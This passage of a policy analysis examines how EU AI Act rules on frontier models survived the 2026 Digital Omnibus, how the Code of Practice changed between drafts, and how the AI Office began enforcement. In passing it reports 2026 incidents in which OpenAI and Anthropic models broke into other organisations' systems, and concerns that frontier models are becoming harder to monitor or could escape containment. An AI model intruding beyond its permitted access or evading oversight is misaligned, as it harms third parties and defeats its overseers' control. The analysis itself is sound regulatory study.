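The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but did not agree on shared limits for risk. CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. The missing limits are a serious flaw, because a shutdown mechanism is of little use if each developer decides for itself when a model has become too dangerous. CeSIA had been working on such limits for over a year, and reported in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* that it had helped organise a workshop on unacceptable risks alongside an AI summit in India. The deadline in the red-lines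 call was now seven weeks away, and governments had agreed to much less than the call's signatories wanted.

In a letter to the EU's heads of government the same month, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain referred openly to loss-of-control incidents. Their demands for full enforcement, verification of providers' claims and an international "Technology Stability Board" were stricter than the promises in the Paris Call. According to Uuk, the organisations wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and then, if necessary, penalties.

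The organisations still ended by arguing that European companies would benefit. They could have justified verifying providers' claims by the need for trust alone, since customers also want honest test results. The international board is harder to defend without talking about danger, because a company choosing a chatbot doesn't need one. Keeping the economic argument made sense given the audience. The54 had sent the same heads of government a letter in October, and its first chapter was titled "Simplification over Suffocation".

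### Whether events favoured either approach

Advocates of quieter language can point out that officials returned to the subject because of incidents rather than years of warnings. FLI had written about models causing unintended harm in 2023, and CeSIA had launched its red-lines call ten months before the Hugging Face breach. On this view, advocates lost little by talking about trust and sovereignty in 2025, because few officials would have acted on a warning without an incident. Nobody can test this, since the incidents, the company leaders' statements and the advocates' own work all happened at around the same time.

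It is now harder to argue that talk of loss of control drives a Brussels audience away. By autumn 2026 the commissioner responsible for simplifying digital law was discussing it on television, and Axel Voss, a conservative, was complaining that the Commission enforced the relevant duties too weakly. CeSIA and The Future Society could refer to what they had already said, while an organisation that had defended the rules only as good for business would have found it awkward to start talking about rogue agents that summer.

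The prediction that silence would leave officials unprepared also has some support. The EU's 2025 preparedness strategy did not mention AI, and the AI Office's safety unit was still small when its enforcement powers began. But silence was not the only cause. Officials can hear a warning and still spend the money elsewhere, and advocates had publicly asked for a much larger unit a year earlier.

Advocates who favour blunt language also have to explain why so little followed once officials adopted it. The Paris Call contained no shared limits on risk. According to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to strengthen regulation, because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. Advocates still had to answer the competitiveness objection after officials took up the blunt language.

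Officials who learned about frontier risk from the incidents of 2026 mostly learned about hacking, and could still regard the duty to test for biological weapons as speculative. Advocates who want to protect that duty can't wait for a biological incident before making their case, because the first one might kill many people.

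## Whether the reframing protected the systemic-risk rules

By December 2026 the systemic-risk rules were still law and the AI Office was using them to question developers, while lawmakers had postponed the high-risk rules. Safety advocates had kept most of what they wanted through two years of pressure to simplify. Their new arguments are one of several possible causes. How well the rules survived depends on whether one looks at the detailed duties in the Code of Practice, the text of the AI Act or the Commission's enforcement.

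### How the safety duties changed between drafts of the Code

Article 55 leaves its key terms open, so the drafters of the Code could have weakened the rules a great deal without any change in the law. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025. They weakened some duties but, after an early setback, strengthened the provisions on outside testing, which safety advocates had requested for years.

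The first draft called for independent experts to assess providers' models but left open when this was necessary. The second draft, as CSIS reported, reserved pre-release external assessment for residual cases. The third draft made it the normal rule, with an exception for models that a provider could show were sufficiently safe. The final Code keeps that approach, requiring a provider to have qualified outsiders test its model unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one, or the provider has searched early and found no suitable evaluator.

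Both exceptions could be large, because the provider itself compares its model with the earlier one and qualified evaluators are scarce. The final duty therefore falls short of the mandatory testing that academics and organisations requested in June 2025, but it is much closer to their position than the second draft was.

The drafters made this change by March 2025, a month after JD Vance's speech in Paris and Meta's announcement that it would not sign. The best-known economic defences of the Code were published in June and July, too late to have influenced it. Comments that advocates sent directly to the drafters are a more likely influence, and some of the experts leading the work, such as Yoshua Bengio, already thought outside testing was important.

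Incident reporting rules also became more concrete. The first draft added little to the Act's duty to report serious incidents without undue delay, while the final Code sets fixed deadlines. However, the third draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights optional, and the final text only partly reversed that change.

The drafters also made concessions to companies. They dropped the interim reports that providers would have sent to the AI Office before release, as well as a separate commitment to protect whistleblowers. Developers had objected to checking twice a year that they were following their own safety frameworks, and the drafters reduced this to once a year in the final text. Caroli and Uuk, who followed the drafting closely, thought the final text was much weaker than earlier versions. Their judgment is fair for oversight before release, but not for external testing or incident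 reporting.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The July 2026 amendment dealt mainly with high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delays the duties for sensitive uses such as hiring by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. AI in machinery will mostly follow the existing machinery law instead of the AI Act. Companies must still help their staff understand AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

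The package delays the high-risk rules and removes some of their detail, but most of the duties remain in the Act. The law firm Paul, Weiss advises companies to treat it as a modest delay and clarification, and points out that lawmakers kept a simplified version of the registration duty that the Commission had wanted to remove. Raposo (2026) complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that Brussels had only gained time.

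The model rules came through with even less damage. The regulation amends Article 50 and then Article 56, and leaves Articles 51 to 55 as they were. The compute threshold that Draghi had criticised in 2024 is still 10^25 operations, and the four duties in Article 55 are the same. The regulation did make some smaller changes that affect model providers or their supervisor:

- The Commission lost its power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act. It now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and providers can rely on a code that passes.
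- Model providers may exceptionally process sensitive personal data, such as data about ethnicity, to find and correct bias. Strict conditions apply.
- The AI Office became the only supervisor of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model when companies in the same group make both. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.
- The preamble states that the Commission should give the AI Office adequate money and enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

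The first change removed a threat that defenders of a strict Code had relied on. In June 2025 Nemitz and Oueslati had warned companies that the Commission could adopt the Code without their agreement and make it the official measure of compliance. The Commission can no longer do that, though it can still set common rules if it finds a code inadequate. Companies that reject the Code therefore still face some pressure, but they have less reason to fear that it will become binding.

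The AI Office's wider role could help or hurt enforcement of Article 55. One supervisor can now trace a problem from a chatbot to the model behind it. But the office also has more systems to watch, and the sentence about resources is in the preamble, so it creates no duty to spend money. That sentence also expressly leaves the EU's budget procedure unaffected.

The Commission expected almost no savings from the model rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports estimated savings of up to €429.5 million a year from the changes the Commission first proposed. Ending the AI literacy duty accounts for €222.75 million, the later dates for high-risk systems for up to €204 million, and easier terms for small mid-cap companies for €2.5 million. Together these come to €429.25 million, nearly the whole total.

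Repealing Article 55 would have added little to the Commission's figure. At €1 million for each of 15 providers, it would have saved €15 million, or about 3.5% of that figure. Meta and others expected higher costs, but an official looking for savings across the European economy would still have found larger ones elsewhere. That would have been true even if safety advocates had never pointed out how few firms the rules cover.

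### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, the date set in the original Act. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information. Fines for breaking the model rules can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

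The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in Europe, had found the office's earlier approach "very cooperative". He writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the office now expects providers to have their documents ready. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about Article 55.

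Henna Virkkunen described those questions to the news site Euractiv. The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that only some developers of the most advanced models received them, because the Commission was already in close contact with others. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The safety questions went to fewer companies partly because Article 55 covers few providers.

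OpenAI and Anthropic came under closer scrutiny because their models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen told the Act's Scientific Panel on 9 October that the questions covered whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such tests, because it has an exemption for research.

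The Commission asked the two companies for more information in November. According to Uuk's summary of an article by the news service Rapporteur, a spokesperson said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question goes beyond the summer's hacks, because much of a provider's risk assessment depends on being able to see what its model is doing.

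Four months after the enforcement powers began, the only publicly known enforcement steps were requests for information. It is too early to call this lenient. The EU's law on online platforms began to bind the largest ones in August 2023, and the Commission issued its first fine under that law more than two years later, against X in December 2025. Developers also had reason to take the requests seriously, since incomplete answers can lead to evaluations and penalties.

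Staffing is a clearer weakness. In July, The Next Web counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, and in September the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40. Even if all 38 people the Commission announced on 31 July had joined the 36, the unit would have had 74, well short of the 100 that academics and organisations had requested a year earlier.

According to Uuk, Axel Voss criticised enforcement of the duties on loss of control in a podcast interview and also said that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast-changing technology. Voss belongs to the same German party as Ursula von der Leyen, and their political group has pushed for lighter regulation, so his complaint is evidence that support for strict model rules extends beyond the usual critics of industry. It is also evidence that keeping Article 55 in the law did not satisfy everyone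 who wanted it to work.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, writes that providers still largely decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Even with full access to a provider's documents, an official may see the results of these decisions but not the reasons for them, and more staff would not automatically solve this problem. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, so that the AI Office can compare companies without forcing them all to make the same ones. Until something like this exists, a company could satisfy much of Article 55 by meeting a standard it has set for itself.

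### What each explanation predicts

Several explanations could account for a Code that kept its main safety duties, an Omnibus that spared the model rules and an AI Office that started to enforce them. They can all be partly true, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Reframing | Officials give the advocates' reasons, and rules defended in economic terms do better than other rules |
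| Duties already in force and a signed Code | Pressure on the model rules falls after August 2025, and rules that do not yet apply are easier to postpone |
| European industry's priorities | Business lobbying concentrates on high-risk systems |
| Missing standards | Lawmakers delay only the rules for which companies lack technical guidance |
| Advocates' expertise and access | Advocates have more influence on technical documents than on political decisions |
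| The incidents of 2026 | Officials become stricter after the summer of 2026, but not before |

The summer's incidents came too late to explain why the Omnibus spared Article 55. The Commission had already left the article's duties alone in its proposal of 19 November 2025. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its final position on 16 June, and national governments gave their approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach three weeks later. Concern about Anthropic's Mythos in the spring might have discouraged lawmakers from adding cuts of their own, but it cannot explain the Commission's earlier proposal.

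The incidents are a much better explanation for what happened afterwards. *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that senior Commission officials responded to them on 31 July by saying that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. The November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were about the incidents. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Enforcement would have begun in August anyway, but without the breaches the AI Office would have had less reason to start with security and containment.

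The Commission also made the security argument publicly too late for it to protect the model rules from the Omnibus. It first tied the AI Act to its preparedness strategy in the cybersecurity plan of 7 July 2026, after both Parliament and governments had approved that amendment. Officials may have held this view earlier in private.

The other economic arguments are too old for a simple before-and-after comparison. FLI and others were already claiming in 2023 that rules would build trust and help small companies, and lawmakers kept the rules for AI models that year against the wishes of Germany, France and Italy. The Draghi report made such arguments more prominent, but advocates did not switch from one set of reasons to another at any one point.

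### Missing standards and a finished Code

According to the law's preamble, the high-risk rules were delayed because standards were late, many countries had not yet set up supervisory authorities, and applying the rules on time would have raised companies' costs. None of this applied to the frontier rules in November 2025. Providers of frontier models had a finished Code, the Commission had published guidelines, and the AI Office would supervise them.

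The stated reason for delay, missing standards, does not explain everything in the Omnibus. The Commission proposed applying the high-risk rules once standards were available, with a final deadline. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the rules will apply on those dates whether or not the standards are ready. They also softened the AI literacy duty, which never depended on technical standards. A wish to reduce burdens clearly played a part, but missing standards helped determine which burdens looked easiest to postpone.

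Only months earlier, companies could have made a similar complaint about the model rules. The Code missed its May 2025 deadline and appeared three weeks before the duties applied. Kroet and Genovese report in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* that Google and others asked for a grace period to comply with it. The Commission refused to postpone the Act's deadlines that July. Duties in force and a signed Code cannot explain the refusal, because the duties did not yet apply and most developers had not yet signed.

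But the refusal also covered the high-risk rules, and four months later the Commission proposed to delay them. By then the model duties were in force, most large developers had signed the Code, and companies had a first year without enforcement to adjust. Delaying the model duties would have suspended rules that companies had already prepared for. The high-risk rules had not yet taken effect, and few companies had everything they needed to comply with them. This contrast is good evidence that a finished Code and active duties protected the model rules that autumn.

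Safety advocates deserve some credit for that protection, even if their economic arguments had no effect. They helped write a Code that companies could use, and pressed the Commission to finish it without a long delay. If the Code had failed, the model rules would have had the same weakness as the high-risk rules. But the Commission and the thirteen independent experts did most of the work, and model providers also contributed.

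### What companies asked for

Business groups lobbied on the Omnibus mostly about high-risk systems. Niestadt mentions that businesses requested a new high-risk timetable in responses to the Commission's call for evidence in autumn 2025, and that NGOs and citizens opposed it. Telecoms companies later wanted the high-risk rules delayed until a year after standards were in place. CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, asked for fixed dates and more time for labelling AI-generated content. The joint industry statement of March 2026 concerned overlaps with product law.

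This fits the structure of European industry, which has many manufacturers, banks and hospitals that use AI but very few developers of frontier models. A German machine maker gains nothing directly if OpenAI can skip a safety test, and may even benefit from the test. It does have a strong interest in not having to certify its own products twice.

This evidence is less clear because companies usually lobby on the proposal in front of them. Once the Commission had left Articles 51 to 55 out of its proposal, it would have been difficult to ask lawmakers to add them. Companies' requests from earlier in 2025 are better evidence. The chief executives' letter that July asked for a two-year delay to both sets of rules, and in October Meta asked the Commission to remove the model rules entirely. The Commission refused to delay or remove the model rules.

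Some powerful companies did want weaker model rules, but they were fewer and less united than the companies that wanted relief from the high-risk rules. Mistral had signed both the July letter and the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had also signed the Code, which would have made it awkward for them to claim they could not meet its duties. Meta's opposition was more consistent, but an American company that had refused to sign the Code was a poor representative for European industry.

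### Draghi's exception for the model rules

In a September 2025 speech, Mario Draghi distinguished between the two sets of rules. He called the AI Act "a source of uncertainty", but said that its first rules had "landed without major complications". He asked for a pause only on the high-risk stage, until policymakers better understood its drawbacks. The Commission drew much the same distinction two months later.

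Kroet and Genovese report that Draghi gave two practical reasons for his milder view of the model rules. Most major developers had signed codes of practice, and the codes and the Commission's August guidelines had made responsibilities clearer. He did not say in that passage that the rules would speed up adoption, defend Europe's sovereignty or protect it from attack. This supports the view that the signed Code mattered more than the reframing.

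Nemitz and Oueslati had urged the Commission that June to stop treating signatures as the measure of success. Their worry was sensible, but later events count somewhat against their advice. Once companies had signed, the best-known critic of European overregulation cited their signatures as evidence that the rules were workable. A stricter Code that nobody signed might have been an easier target for the Omnibus.

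Advocates can rightly reply that Draghi's reasoning resembles the defence that Caroli and Uuk published in July, which was that the rules were ready and most of the firms concerned already followed similar practices. But there is no evidence that he got the idea from them. Anyone who read the list of signatories that August could have reached the same conclusion.

### The same arguments for the high-risk rules

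Defenders of the high-risk rules also reframed their case, with a worse result. In July 2025, rights groups presented fundamental rights as a competitive advantage. In an April 2026 letter, 40 groups again appealed to trust and European sovereignty while asking lawmakers to reject the Omnibus. Lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules anyway. Economic language was therefore not enough to protect them, even though surveys suggest the public cares more about high-risk uses of AI than about frontier models.

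The April letter is a weak test by itself because it came late. National governments had settled their negotiating position on 13 March and the Parliament on 26 March, so the main decisions were hard to reverse. The July 2025 letter is a fairer comparison because it came four months before the Commission's proposal. Rights groups also asked for more than safety advocates did, because they opposed the whole amendment while safety advocates needed only a few articles to stay unchanged.

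Lawmakers kept the registration duty, which was a win for the groups, but Paul, Weiss attributes this to objections from the EU's data protection authorities. Those authorities have an official role in the process that campaign groups lack, and their joint opinion was about supervision and rights. That official role may have mattered more here than the choice of argument.

Lawmakers also added a ban to the AI Act through a law meant to simplify it. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The European Union justifies the ban by the severe harm to victims, not by any benefit to competitiveness. The ban came while regulators were investigating sexualised images made with X's Grok chatbot.

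The ban shows that a rule can succeed in this political climate without an economic argument, at least when the harm is visible and few people will defend the conduct. Frontier risks met neither condition in 2025, because advocates could point to no victims of an AI-designed pathogen and many people would defend developing better models. Safety advocates might reasonably have thought they needed economic arguments more than campaigners against abuse did.

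### Whether officials repeated the advocates' reasons

If the reframing worked, some officials should have given the same reasons for their decisions. Virkkunen, the best example, called enforcement a step towards AI "that people and businesses can understand and trust" when it began (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). In August 2025 the Commission answered an American tariff threat by asserting the EU's "sovereign right" to regulate economic activity on its territory, according to Kroet and Genovese.

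Neither statement is strong evidence of advocates' influence. The Commission had talked about trustworthy AI long before the Draghi report, and it would defend its right to regulate against almost any foreign threat. Both statements also covered far more than the frontier rules. Virkkunen's was about several parts of the Act taking effect, including labels for AI-generated images, and the reply to Washington was about digital laws in general.

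No official appears to have said publicly that the Omnibus spared Article 55 because it binds only a few firms, or because weakening it would shift work to start-ups. Such a statement would more closely match the advocates' arguments. The Commission described the amendments as technical and skipped the impact assessment, where it would have had to explain its choice. Its internal papers from autumn 2025 might show whether anyone proposed changing the model rules and why others disagreed. Interviews with the officials who wrote the proposal would also help.

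The public record shows clearer signs of advocates' influence on demands that had little to do with competitiveness. The preamble to the Omnibus calls for more technical staff at the AI Office, much as safety advocates and five members of the Parliament had done. The first requests for information covered outside evaluators' access, which advocates had tried to guarantee in the Code. Specialists notice such details, so advocates' expertise and access to policymakers seem a better explanation than reframing. Even in these cases, officials may have seen the same problems themselves.

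The rules' survival is also weak evidence that the reframing worked, because they would probably have survived anyway. To use invented numbers, if they had a 90% chance of surviving the Omnibus when the reframing worked and an 80% chance when it did nothing, their survival should raise someone's estimate that it worked from 50% to only about 53% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8)). Stronger evidence would require a case in which the rules were in serious danger and a particular argument changed a decision-maker's mind.

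### What research on lobbying suggests

Studies of framing across many issues help with the problem of judging from a single case. In *Framing in context* (2015), the political scientists Heike Klüver, Christine Mahoney and Marc Opper examined how interest groups choose their frames. They used computer-assisted analysis of the groups' submissions to European Commission consultations. The choice varied with the type of group and with the Commission department in charge.

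This makes the advocates' behaviour look ordinary. A department responsible for industry receives more economic arguments than one responsible for health, so groups would talk more about competitiveness when the whole Commission made it a priority. The study explains why groups choose a frame but does not test whether the choice gets them what they want.

In *Framing by the Flock* (2019), Wiebke Marie Junk and Anne Rasmussen directly tested whether framing was linked to advocates' success. For 50 policy issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, they compared which aspects of an issue advocates stressed in the news media with whether those advocates got the policy they wanted. Frames were linked to success when a whole camp of like-minded advocates used them, but an individual advocate's frame mattered little by itself.

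If that result carries over to Brussels, the defenders of the frontier rules were in a mixed position. Many agreed that rules would build trust, and the letters of 2025 repeated a few economic claims. But some stressed the small number of firms, others American pressure or cyberattacks, and several kept talking about catastrophe. Using so many arguments can reach more kinds of listeners, but it may prevent any one argument from becoming the accepted way to see the issue. However, the study covered national politics and arguments in the media, whereas much of the work on the Code took place in technical meetings.

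American research suggests that successful reframing is rare. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, examined 98 issues in Washington and found that only about 4% were reframed over four years. More than half saw no policy change in that time. Existing policy had a large advantage because its defenders only had to block a change, while challengers had to build a majority for it.

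The idea that existing policy has an advantage over proposed changes fits the AI Act better after August 2025 than before. Until then, safety advocates needed the drafters to write a strong Code and the Commission to let the duties begin on time. Afterwards, opponents had to persuade the Commission to propose a change to Article 55, or a majority of lawmakers to add one. But lawmakers did change the high-risk rules, which were also existing law but not yet in use, so being in use evidently protected rules more than being enacted did.

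Opponents of the model rules may soon get a better opportunity in the Commission's "fitness check", an ongoing review of the combined effect of all the EU's digital laws. Niestadt describes it as the second step of the Commission's simplification programme. Missing standards will not draw attention away from Article 55 in that review, and companies will be able to describe what compliance has cost them. Safety advocates will have more evidence than they had in 2025, including real incidents and, if the AI Office publishes enough of its work, examples of dangers that the rules helped to find.
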